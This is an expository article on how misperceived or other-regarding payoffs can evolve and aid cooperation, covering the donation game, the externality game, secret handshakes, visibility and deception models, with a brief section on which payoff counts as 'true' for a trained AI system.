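# When agents misperceive their own payoffs and it helps them cooperate

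## True payoffs, perceived payoffs and social dilemmas

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do as well. Game theorists assign each player a number, called a payoff, for each outcome, and usually assume that players know their own payoffs and care about nothing else. Many agents don't fit these assumptions. People care about their friends and resent their rivals. Members of a team overrate their own contribution. Owners tell managers to chase sales as well as profit, and engineers train software on rewards that only approximate what they want from it. When such an agent acts alone, it normally does worse than one that sees its own interest clearly and pursues it. Among other agents it sometimes does better, because the others treat it differently or because it ends up dealing with different partners.

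An agent's *true payoff* is what it, or the person it acts for, actually gains from an outcome. Biologists call this fitness, and economists who model evolution call it material payoff. The agent's *perceived payoff* is the one it acts on. A *distortion* is any systematic gap between the two. A *selfish* agent has no distortion, because it pursues its own true payoff and counts it correctly. Someone who wants only money but miscounts it is not selfish in this sense.

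### The donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a conflict between individual and joint interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first studied it in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners and a prosecutor.

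A version without prisoners is easier to calculate with. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to pay a cost of 1 in order to give the other a benefit of 3. Paying is cooperating and keeping the money is defecting. One player's true payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Ordinary exchange has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other prefers, and each must choose whether to keep it or give it away. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, their gains over the starting position are the numbers in the table.

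A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defection is therefore a *dominant* choice, and a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both players get 0 when they both defect, although both would get 2 if they both cooperated. A *social dilemma* is any situation like this, in which each agent's individually best choice leaves all of them worse off than another outcome they could reach together.

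### Where a distortion can come from

An agent's perceived payoffs can differ from its true ones because it is mistaken about what it gains from different outcomes. They can also differ because the agent knows what it gains but wants something else as well, such as to help or harm another agent. Or they may differ because someone else set the agent's objective.

The simplest case is a preference, where an agent adds α times the other player's true payoff to its own. The number α is the agent's *welfare weight*, which is positive for altruism, negative for spite and zero for selfishness. If the other player cooperates, the agent perceives a payoff of 2 + 2α from cooperating and 3 − α from defecting. If the other player defects, it perceives −1 + 3α from cooperating and 0 from defecting. In both cases, cooperating looks better when α exceeds 1/3, so the agent then cooperates whatever it expects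 the other player to do. In general, the threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit.

A mistaken belief can lead to the same choices as concern for the other player. When α = 1/2, the four payoffs in the table become perceived payoffs of 3, 0.5, 2.5 and 0. A player with no interest in the other perceives the same four payoffs, and makes the same choices, if it wrongly believes that it gains 0.5 from each gift it makes, when it actually loses 1, and that each gift it receives is worth 2.5. A manager whose employer has said to maximise the firm's gain plus half of the other firm's also makes these choices.

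An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the mistaken believer, the altruist and the manager apart until circumstances change. The mistaken believer should start to defect after seeing accurate accounts. The altruist already knows what the accounts show and keeps cooperating anyway. The manager cooperates until the employer changes the instruction, and the true payoff in this case is the employer's. The manager's arrangement is called delegation, and owners can profit from giving a manager an objective that differs from their own.

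Two agents with α = 1/2 earn 2 each, while two selfish agents earn nothing. But when an agent with α = 1/2 meets a selfish one, it gets −1 and its opponent gets 3. Suppose pairs form at random in a population where a share *p* are altruists with α = 1/2 and the rest are selfish. An altruist then averages 3*p* − 1 and a selfish agent averages 3*p*. The selfish agent earns 1 more whatever the value of *p*, even though a population of only altruists would earn far more than one with none. How, then, could the distortion benefit the agent that has it?

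### Binding oneself, and when it fails

One answer came from the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows all this, so bluffing is useless. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making some outcomes worse for himself, but only if the seller can see that he has made the bet. Otherwise he has given up flexibility for nothing. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a recollection from 1993, Schelling traced the idea to graduate school, where he had read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book. He then saw the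 idea at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, extended it to the mind itself: "It may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational" (Schelling, 1980).

A bet is a deliberate way to bind oneself, and Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that character can do the same. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is an advantage where trust matters. Frank built a model in which tastes emerge because they bind people to actions that will later look unattractive. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what became the standard method, in which preferences determine choices and the true payoffs from those choices determine which preferences spread through evolution. In their example, the players knew each other's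 preferences and a taste for reciprocity was stable, as Alger and Weibull (2018) recount in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, credits Frank, Güth and Yaari with starting the field.

None of this helps the simple altruist in the donation game. Even if it visibly and irrevocably commits to cooperating, the selfish player defects, because defecting is its best choice whatever the altruist does, and collects 3 instead of 0. Schelling observed, in a game of the same type, that if both players move at once, both must be able to make enforceable promises. One player's promise is enough only when they move in turn, so that the other can go first and rely on it.

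Commitment works on selfish players when their best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. Alger and Weibull use the hawk-dove game, a contest in which two fighters get −1 each, two players who yield get 2 each, and a fighter facing someone who yields gets 4 while the other gets 0. Two selfish players each fight with probability 2/3 and get 2/3 on average. If one of them visibly has preferences that make fighting its dominant choice, the selfish opponent does best to yield. This distortion raises the fighter's payoff from 2/3 to 4 and lowers the accurate player's from 2/3 to 0.

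### Three channels

If the other player's choice is fixed, a selfish agent already picks whatever is best for itself, and a distorted agent picks the same thing or something worse. The exception is an agent that makes two errors that happen to cancel; Alger and Weibull note that preferences other than selfish ones can be stable even in solitary decisions if perception is faulty. Otherwise, any net gain from a distortion has to come from what the other players do. They may respond to the distortion, similar agents may meet more often than they would by chance, or the distortion may change what others learn.

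In the donation game, a selfish partner won't respond to unconditional kindness, but a partner with suitable preferences can respond to a matching preference. Alger and Weibull construct an agent with such a preference for a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different numbers. Here, such an agent would value mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2 and count its other payoffs correctly. It would no longer want to exploit a cooperator, because exploiting it yields only 3, but it would still prefer to defect against a defector. It would cooperate if it thought the other agent would do so with a probability above one half.

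When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, this agent defects against selfish players and gets 0, as they do. With its own kind it can get 2. If such agents make up a share *s* of a randomly paired population and cooperate whenever they meet, they average 2*s*, while selfish players average 0. They also avoid the simple altruist's loss of 1. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium between two of them, so they may fail to cooperate. Their advantage also depends on *observability*, the degree to which others can tell an agent's perceived payoffs before they act, because a selfish player who passes for one of them gets 3.

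Philosophers have disputed whether this counts as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reply to Frank that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, has two equilibria, one of which everybody prefers, and the agent just described does perceive an assurance game when it meets its own kind. The objection looks correct on that point, because dominance reasoning applies to the payoffs that players act on, and nobody here chooses an action that is dominated under the payoffs they perceive. But the true payoffs, which determine who prospers, are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement goes away once the true and perceived payoff tables have separate names.

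**Matching.** Altruists can do well even if nobody can tell who is an altruist, provided they meet each other often enough. Suppose altruists who always cooperate are rare, but each has probability σ of being paired with another altruist. They average 2σ − (1 − σ), or 3σ − 1, while the selfish majority, who almost always meet each other, average 0. The altruists do better once σ exceeds 1/3, the same ratio of cost to benefit that α had to exceed. Alger and Weibull point out that people interact mostly within geographic, cultural and linguistic groups, so carriers of a new trait may often meet each other without knowing it. Among siblings, σ can reach 1/2 for a rare inherited trait, depending on how the trait is passed on. Altruists would then average 0.5 in this game.

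Beliefs about others can also influence who chooses to interact. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied a prisoner's dilemma that players could decline to enter. People tend to predict others' behaviour from their own, so would-be cooperators expect cooperation and enter, while would-be defectors expect defection and more often stay out. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, intending cooperators did better when they could stay out than when they had to play, and intending defectors generally did worse. Under some conditions the cooperators did better than the defectors, even though they had no special ability to spot trustworthy partners.

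A partner that adjusts by trial and error needs only a record of the payoffs from its own choices, not insight into anyone's preferences. Unconditional generosity won't teach such a partner to cooperate, because against a player who always cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2, and any competent learner will discover this.

A learner gets different evidence when its partner cooperates conditionally. Suppose a player cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects, a strategy that John Nash described in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the partner can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation. Defecting immediately gives it 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is better when δ is above 1/3. Even a perfectly selfish learner would then settle on cooperation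 if it kept cooperating long enough to discover this. But two selfish learners may both slide into defection before either has seen what sustained cooperation is worth. An agent that places extra value on mutual cooperation might hold out longer, and so give its partner the experience it needs. Whether real learning systems behave this way is an empirical question.

### Whose payoff, for an AI system

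For a person, or an animal in a model of evolution, it is usually clear whose gain counts as the true payoff. For a trained AI system, the true payoff could be at least three things: the training reward, which is the number that training adjusts the system to increase; the designer's aim, which the reward stands in for; or the interest of the user on whose behalf the system acts. The system itself may pursue none of these, because training favours behaviour that scored well, and behaviour can score well for many reasons.

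Suppose a company trains two assistants to play the donation game for two customers, and rewards each assistant with the sum of both customers' gains. An assistant that cooperates maximises its reward, so its perceived payoffs are not distorted relative to that reward. Relative to its own customer's interest, it behaves like an altruist with a welfare weight of 1, and that customer loses 1 every time the assistant meets a competitor's selfish assistant. Whether its perceived payoffs are distorted relative to the designer's aim depends on whether the company wanted good outcomes for both customers or a tough negotiator for each.

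The payoff chosen as the standard also affects what might remove the distortion. Further training on the same reward won't, because nothing is wrong by that measure. A customer who notices a run of losses may switch to another product, but this pressure is slower and works through different people. Calling an AI system altruistic, spiteful or wrong about its own payoff is therefore not very informative unless we specify which payoff we mean.

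## Altruism and spite that the other player can see

In the donation game, a selfish partner defects whatever it sees, but in many real situations a player's best choice depends on what the other does. How hard one business partner works, for example, often affects how much effort is worthwhile for the other, so a visible preference can change what even a selfish partner does. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, analysed a simple game of this kind in which players could be selfish or altruistic. Bolle (2000) added spite in a comment with the same title, and Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, extended the result to a wider range of cases.

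### The externality game

Two players choose efforts *x* and *y* at the same time. The first earns *x*(*m* + *ky* − *x*) and the second earns *y*(*m* + *kx* − *y*). The positive number *m* is the basic return on a unit of effort. Multiplying out the first payoff gives a −*x*² term, which reduces the payoff at an increasing rate as effort grows. The externality *k* is positive when each player's effort makes the other's more productive, and negative when it makes the other's less productive, as with two users of a common resource.

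The same formula also describes two firms with no production costs, as 鵜野 explains in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese review of Bester and Güth's paper. If the firms choose prices for competing products, *x* is a price, the bracket is the quantity sold and *k* lies between 0 and 1. If they choose quantities, *x* is a quantity, the bracket is the price and *k* lies between −1 and 0.

A player with welfare weight α maximises

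*x*(*m* + *ky* − *x*) + α*y*(*m* + *kx* − *y*)

A little more effort changes the first part at the rate *m* + *ky* − 2*x* and the second at the rate α*ky*. The player stops where these add up to zero, which gives its best reply:

*x* = (*m* + *k*(1 + α)*y*)/2

With *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, a selfish player who expects the other to choose 0.6 picks 0.65, and one with α = 1/3 picks 0.7. If the other player's weight is β, its best reply is *y* = (*m* + *k*(1 + β)*x*)/2. Substituting one reply into the other gives the equilibrium:

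*x* = *m*(2 + *k*(1 + α)) / (4 − *k*²(1 + α)(1 + β))

The formula for *y* has β in place of α in the numerator. When both players have the same weight, both formulas simplify to *x* = *y* = *m*/(2 − *k*(1 + α)). Two selfish players with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 each put in 0.667 and earn 0.444. Two full altruists, with α = 1, each put in 1 and earn 0.5, which gives the highest possible joint payoff.

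Bester and Güth assume that the players know each other's weights and play this equilibrium. That knowledge matters because only selfishness is stable when preferences are hidden, as Possajennikov (1999) found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*.

### The weight that selection favours

As in Güth and Yaari's method, true payoffs determine which weights spread. A weight is *evolutionarily stable* if a population with it would drive out a small number of newcomers with any other weight.

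The stable weight can be found quickly. A change in the first player's weight affects the second player only by changing the effort the second expects from the first, so it can only move the outcome along the second's best-reply line. The first player's most profitable weight is the one that leads to the point on that line where the first player's true payoff is highest.

Along the line, one more unit of *x* changes *y* by *k*(1 + β)/2, and each unit of *y* is worth *kx* to the first player. Its true payoff is therefore highest where

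*m* + *ky* − 2*x* + *k*²(1 + β)*x*/2 = 0

The player actually chooses its effort by a different rule, *m* + *ky* − 2*x* + α*ky* = 0. The two conditions agree when α*y* = *k*(1 + β)*x*/2. In a population where everyone has the same weight, β equals α and *y* equals *x*, so α = *k*(1 + α)/2. Solving for α gives

α = *k*/(2 − *k*)

This is the weight in the papers. Bester and Güth put a weight on the player's own payoff and the remainder on the other's, and find that the stable weight on the player's own is 1 − *k*/2, which is equivalent. In the step before the solution, *k*(1 + α)/2 is the slope of the other player's best reply, so the favoured weight on the other's payoff equals the rate at which the other's effort responds to the player's own. With *k* = 0.5 the favoured weight is 1/3, and a partner with that weight adds a third of a unit of effort for each unit the player adds.

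The table shows the row player's true payoff for *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5.

| | Other is selfish | Other has α = 1/3 | Other has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| α = 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| α = 1 | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

The moderate altruist has the highest payoff in every column. Against a selfish partner, it puts in effort of 0.727 instead of 0.667. If the partner's effort stayed at 0.667, the extra effort would reduce the altruist's payoff from 0.444 to 0.441. But the partner sees that it is facing an altruist and, purely out of self-interest, raises its own effort to 0.682, which raises the altruist's payoff to 0.446.

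The selfish partner earns even more, 0.465. Bester and Güth prove that the more altruistic player in a pair always earns less than the other. Altruism can still survive, because its success depends on whether the altruist earns more than a selfish player would have earned in the same position. In a large population, the partner's gain hardly affects how altruists as a group do against everyone else. If these two players were the whole population, the partner's higher payoff would favor selfishness instead.

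Full altruists earn the most as a group, but selection does not lead to full altruism, because a newcomer with α = 1/3 earns 0.520 among them while they earn 0.500 with each other. At the weight selection favours, players gain a little under half of the possible improvement over selfishness. As *k* approaches 1, this share grows and the favoured weight also approaches 1.

Stability doesn't guarantee that a population would reach this weight. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that it would if the population initially contains every weight from −1 to 1 and types with higher average payoffs grow faster. In the proof, selection eliminates the other weights one after another until only *k*/(2 − *k*) remains. The proof covers values of *k* between −0.4 and 0.5, excluding zero, and the examples here fall just outside that range.

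### The same process can favour spite

When *k* is negative, so is *k*/(2 − *k*). For *k* = −0.5, the favoured weight is −0.2, a mild form of spite. These are the row player's true payoffs, again with *m* = 1:

| | Other is selfish | Other has α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.1600 | 0.1558 |
| α = −0.2 | 0.1607 | 0.1563 |

Two selfish players each put in 0.4. A spiteful player puts in 0.421 against a selfish one, who finds effort less worthwhile and cuts back to 0.395. This helps the spiteful player, because the other's effort lowers its payoff. A visibly altruistic player with α = 0.2 puts in less, so its selfish partner raises its effort to 0.405, which lowers the altruist's payoff to 0.1585. Bester and Güth found that selfishness was the stable outcome when *k* was negative because they did not allow negative weights. When Bolle allowed spite, selfishness was no longer stable.

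The second table is a prisoner's dilemma with preferences in place of actions. A player earns more by being spiteful whichever type it meets, but players in a spiteful population earn only 0.156 each, compared with 0.160 in a selfish population and 0.167 in a fully altruistic one. With *k* = 0.5, selection raised everyone's payoff by the same mechanism. Selection favors a distortion because of how the other player responds to it. In this game, the sign of the externality determines whether the resulting population is better or worse off.

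*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) gives a general result for groups whose members all put the same weight on each other's payoffs. At stable equilibria, more altruism can raise the group's total payoff or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. At unstable equilibria, altruistic groups can do worse than selfish or even spiteful ones.

These comparisons leave out anyone who isn't playing, and a distortion that helps the players cooperate may harm their customers. When two firms set prices, the favoured altruism with *k* = 0.5 raises both prices from 0.667 to 0.75, so the firms gain and their customers pay more. When two firms set quantities, the favoured spite with *k* = −0.5 raises output and lowers the price from 0.4 to 0.375.

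### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two players' actions *strategic complements* if more action by one makes the other want to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other want to do less. The terms come from a 1985 paper by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer. In the externality game, a selfish player's best reply has slope *k*/2, so efforts are complements when *k* is positive and substitutes when it is negative. The sign of *k* also determines whether a player's effort helps or hurts the other.

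In other games, an action can hurt the other player yet encourage them to do the same, or help them yet discourage it. Two countries in an arms race hurt each other by arming, and each wants more weapons when the other has more. Two flatmates help each other by cleaning, but each has less reason to clean when the other has already done it.

Whether visible altruism or spite benefits a player depends on how the other player responds. An altruist shifts its action in the direction that benefits the other player. If the actions are complements, the other player shifts the same way, which in a symmetric game benefits the altruist too. For example, a country that visibly cares about its rival arms less, so the rival also arms less. If the actions are substitutes, the other player shifts the opposite way, so a visibly kind flatmate ends up doing most of the cleaning and would do better with some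 spite. Heifetz and colleagues give a general formula for the sign of the favoured distortion. When the distortion is a weight on the other player's payoff, the direction of the externality enters the formula twice and cancels out, so the sign depends only on whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

Under Hamilton's rule, a helpful act spreads when the recipient's gain, multiplied by the relatedness of the two individuals, exceeds the helper's loss. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton’s rules*, show that if evolution shapes rules of behaviour rather than single acts, social dilemmas among relatives produce more cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts when actions are complements and less when they are substitutes.

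In the same game, Heifetz and colleagues find a different pattern when players care only about themselves but may misjudge their own return, *m*. Selection then favours overestimating *m*, whether *k* is positive or negative. The favoured error is *k*²*m*/(4 − 2*k* − *k*²), or about 9% of *m* for *k* = 0.5 and 5% for *k* = −0.5. An optimist works harder than its true payoff warrants. The other player responds by working harder if efforts are complements (*k* > 0) and less if they are substitutes (*k* < 0), and either response benefits the optimist. When two optimists meet, each earns 0.463 for *k* = 0.5, which is more than realists earn together, and 0.155 for *k* = −0.5, which is less.

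### A player who refuses to respond

If visible preferences work by changing the other player's behaviour, that player could refuse to respond to them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), point out that this cannot happen in the earlier models, where every player is assumed to choose a best reply given its preferences. They add players who commit to a fixed effort regardless of whom they meet. Everyone knows that effort in advance, along with the responsive players' weights.

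Commitment does protect against spite. Suppose *k* is again −0.5 and everyone in a population always puts in 0.4, the effort that two selfish players would choose. A spiteful newcomer with α = −0.2 puts in 0.42, but the others don't reduce their effort in response. The newcomer earns 0.1596, less than the 0.1600 it would earn by being selfish. Visible altruism doesn't pay off against a committed population either. With *k* = 0.5 and everyone else fixed at 0.667, a newcomer with α = 1/3 earns 0.441, while a selfish one would earn 0.444.

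But fixed players can't beat a population that already has the favoured weight. A fixed player, like a player with a different weight, can only pick a point on the responsive player's best-reply line, and players with the favoured weight already reach the best point. For *k* = 0.5, that point is an effort of 0.75. A newcomer who always puts in 0.75 earns 0.469 with the altruists and with others like itself, the same as the altruists earn.

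DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore find two possible resting points, one with everyone fixed at the selfish effort and one with everyone responsive at the favoured weight. Both are *neutrally stable* rather than fully evolutionarily stable, which means that no newcomer can do better than the residents, but some can do equally well and selection won't remove them.

Neutral newcomers can matter a good deal once they accumulate. Suppose players fixed at 0.75 drift into the altruistic population. They can't punish anyone for working less, so a slightly less altruistic player now gains from dealing with them and loses almost nothing with the responsive altruists. Even an entirely selfish newcomer has an advantage once about half the population is fixed. Drift can also favour altruism. Selfish but responsive players earn exactly as much as the residents in a population fixed at 0.667, and once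 some of them are present, slightly altruistic players can profit from their responses. The objection removes the earlier prediction that altruism or spite must win, but it doesn't make selfishness inevitable. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply to it themselves by taking into account the burden of keeping a separate commitment for every game.

A welfare weight is only one way of caring about outcomes, and allowing other preferences makes stability harder to achieve. In 2007, as DiGiovanni and colleagues recount, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied games with finitely many actions in which any preference could evolve and everyone could see it. They found that a stable population must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. An inefficient population is vulnerable to newcomers who are indifferent between all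 outcomes, because they can copy the residents when they meet them and cooperate fully with each other. In the externality game with *k* = 0.5, such a newcomer could put in 0.75 against the moderate altruists and earn 0.469, as they do, then put in 1 with its own kind and earn 0.5. With *k* = −0.5, it could match the spiteful residents' 0.156 and earn 0.167 with its own kind.

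## What happens when others cannot see the distortion

In the externality game, altruistic and spiteful players profit because others see their preferences and respond. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that, in almost every game of a very broad class, some amount of almost every kind of distortion benefits the player who has it. Their theorem and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's finding that a stable population must be efficient both assume that players can see each other's preferences, and both conclusions change when preferences are hidden.

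### Why a small distortion costs so little

In the theorem, players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as efforts or prices, and true payoffs vary smoothly with those actions. Each player acts on its true payoff plus an extra term, which could represent concern for the other player, a desire for status or overconfidence. A number τ sets the size of this term. When τ is zero, the term vanishes and the player is selfish. Positive and negative values have opposite effects, as altruism and spite do. The players see each other's τ and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it, in which neither player's action is at the limit of its range.

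Now give one player a slight distortion and leave the other selfish. The first player's true payoff changes at a rate equal to the sum of a direct and an indirect effect:

- direct: the effect of its own action on its payoff × the change in its own action
- indirect: the effect of the other's action on its payoff × the change in the other's action

The direct effect is zero to first order, because the player was already choosing its best action and a small move away from a smooth maximum hardly changes its payoff. The indirect effect is usually not zero, because the other player was choosing what was best for itself, not for the first player. If the indirect effect is negative, a distortion in the opposite direction makes it positive.

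The loss from a small distortion therefore grows with the square of its size, while the gain grows in proportion to its size. In the externality game with *m* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and a selfish opponent, halving a welfare weight from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss to a quarter, from 0.00032 to 0.00008, but cuts the gain only to about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00075.

Heifetz and colleagues devote most of the paper's mathematics to showing that the indirect effect is usually present. It vanishes only by coincidence, and arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs or the extra term would make it reappear. Suppose that every value of τ is present at first and that types with higher true payoffs grow faster. If the population were converging on selfishness, some type with a nonzero τ would earn more than the selfish type and grow at its expense, so the population cannot converge on selfishness. The theorem doesn't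 determine where the population goes instead, or whether anyone is better off there. In the externality game, for example, it could move toward spite.

The theorem does not cover the donation game. A player with a welfare weight of 0.1 still defects, as a selfish player does, so a partner has no change in behavior to respond to. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that games with a finite number of actions need a different analysis that compares whole outcomes instead of small adjustments.

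### Guilt and the secret handshake

In the donation game, a distortion has to be large enough to change a player's choice. Suppose a player feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator, and this lowers its perceived payoff from doing so from 3 to 1. Its perceived payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 |

A guilt-prone player wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, like the earlier agent that places extra value on mutual cooperation. When preferences are visible, guilt-prone players likewise get 0 with selfish partners and can get 2 with each other, so a few of them can invade a selfish population. But they can also get stuck in mutual defection, where they earn no more than selfish players.

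Arthur Robson described the general form of this invasion, known as the *secret handshake*, in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His newcomers carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoffs, and they look for it in everyone they meet. They treat players without the signal just as the residents do, so they lose nothing, and they play with each other in a way that earns both higher payoffs. Robson illustrated this with a coordination game in which a population can be stuck on the worse of two conventions. The newcomers' success lasts in that game because nobody gains by abandoning the better convention once everyone follows it.

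In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the handshakers' success is temporary. With the donation game's payoffs, they earn 2 from each other, but an impostor who gives the signal and then defects earns 3 from each of them. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999), impostors displace the handshakers, everyone ends up giving a signal that has lost its meaning, and a new group with a different handshake can then invade. As mutations become extremely rare, the population spends half its time cooperating on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. A smaller temptation to defect generally led to more cooperation, although in some cases a larger one did.

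Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem relies on the same kind of invasion, but visible preferences replace the signal. An impostor could not pass for a cooperator because its wish to defect would also be visible.

The same visibility produces stable spite in the externality game and efficiency in this theorem because the models allow different newcomers. As DiGiovanni and colleagues explain, restricting the range of preferences can exclude every newcomer capable of a secret handshake. A player with a fixed welfare weight can't both copy spiteful residents and cooperate fully with its own kind, as the indifferent newcomers in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model can. The prediction of efficiency therefore applies to populations where almost any new preference can appear. Where preferences vary in only one respect, Heifetz and colleagues' weaker conclusion is safer to rely on.

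Some kinds of guilt are unstable even when players can see each other's distortions perfectly. Suppose a newcomer is visibly indifferent between all outcomes and cooperates 60% of the time. The guilt-prone player in the table perceives a payoff of 0.8 from cooperating with this newcomer and 0.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. The newcomer then earns 2.4 on average, more than the 2 that guilt-prone players earn with each other.

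Milder guilt gives better protection. If guilt lowers the perceived payoff from exploitation only to 2, the player is willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, but defects if there is any chance that the other person will defect. The newcomer would now lose 0.6 on average. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) uses a preference of this form to prove that cooperation can be stable.

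### When nobody can see preferences

If players cannot see each other's preferences and pairs form at random, a partner's behaviour cannot depend on what a player wants. Every type therefore faces the same mixture of actions, and the types that earn the most are those whose preferences happen to lead them to the action with the highest true payoff against that mixture.

In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that when preferences are hidden, selfish preferences are globally stable in a large set of environments, meaning that a population would return to them from any starting mixture. When preferences are visible, concern about others' payoffs could make selfishness unstable. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (2001) showed that with hidden preferences, the population's overall pattern of play must be a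 Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs, so everyone defects in the donation game. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later confirmed the equilibrium result for their own model.

Even when others cannot see a distortion, it can persist once it stops affecting behaviour, because selection acts on what players do. Take a population of guilt-prone players who all cooperate, and suppose that players know the mix of types but not which type they are facing. Selfish newcomers earn 3 from each cooperator and multiply. A guilt-prone player cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate, so once selfish players make up more than half of the population, the guilt-prone ones defect too. Everyone then earns 0, so selection no longer works against guilt, and close to half of the population may still have it.

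### What a glimpse can do

Real partners often know something about each other. Suppose that both players see each other's preferences in a share *p* of meetings, and neither does in the rest. While guilt-prone players are rare, they defect when they cannot see their partner's preferences, since most partners are selfish, and cooperate when they recognise another guilt-prone player. They can invade a selfish population for any *p* above zero.

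Once almost everyone is guilt-prone, guilt-prone players can cooperate with strangers too and still earn close to 2. A selfish newcomer gets 3 when nobody recognises it and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3(1 − *p*). Cooperation with strangers can therefore survive selfish newcomers only if *p* is above 1/3. If *p* is lower, guilt-prone players can still do well by cooperating with those they recognise, but most meetings end in defection.

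Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied such intermediate cases for games in general. They found, as Wang and Wu (2026) recount in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, that stable play must still be efficient when visibility is nearly complete, and must still be a Nash equilibrium when visibility is nearly absent. But even a *strict* Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone does worse, can become unstable when players have a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences, a result Pardo (2017) calls surprising in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*. In the donation game, for example, guilt can invade mutual defection at any positive *p*.

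Pardo shows that this fragility depends on the rare glimpse being fully revealing. If players receive almost uninformative clues, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often the clues arrive. Suppose 1% of the population is guilt-prone, and that 60% of guilt-prone players blush, compared with 40% of selfish ones. A player who blushes then has only about a 1.5% chance of being guilt-prone. Even a guilt-prone partner would defect, so blushing can't start cooperation.

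Noise matters less in continuous games. Heifetz and colleagues revisit the externality game, in which players misjudge their own return, and add random noise to what each player sees of the other's error. The noise has a limited range, so large differences remain visible. Selection again fails to produce accurate players. If the initial errors lie within a wide enough but limited range, selection leads to the same overestimate as under perfect visibility. Heifetz and colleagues report similar results when preferences stay hidden in some share of meetings, and when players can give up some payoff to appear different from what they are.

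The logic of Heifetz and colleagues' main proof suggests why a distortion can help even if others only occasionally notice it. If the other player notices it a tenth of the time, the benefit falls to roughly a tenth, but the loss is still proportional to the square of the distortion, so a sufficiently small distortion still produces a net gain. Heifetz and colleagues could not turn this into a general theorem, because games with noisy information typically have a continuum of equilibria, and a distortion can help in some but not in others.

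### Faked preferences

These models take visibility as given, but the ability to hide or fake a preference can evolve too, just as blushes and facial expressions did. Robson and the economist Larry Samuelson wrote in 2011 that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", in a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote.

Heller and Mohlin's model gives each player a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, with higher levels reducing the player's payoff more. When two players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that belief. If the deception fails, or if both players have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

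Even with such powerful deception, Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games with finitely many actions, a population can be stable only if everyone plays efficiently. Their argument again relies on a secret handshake, this time among the most sophisticated players, who can't deceive each other. If those players were not already cooperating fully, equally sophisticated newcomers could copy their behaviour towards everyone else but get higher payoffs with each other.

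Deception changes whether a stable population exists at all. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated players. If players can punish a deviation, efficient play is stable exactly when the most anyone could gain by deviating is no larger than this cost.

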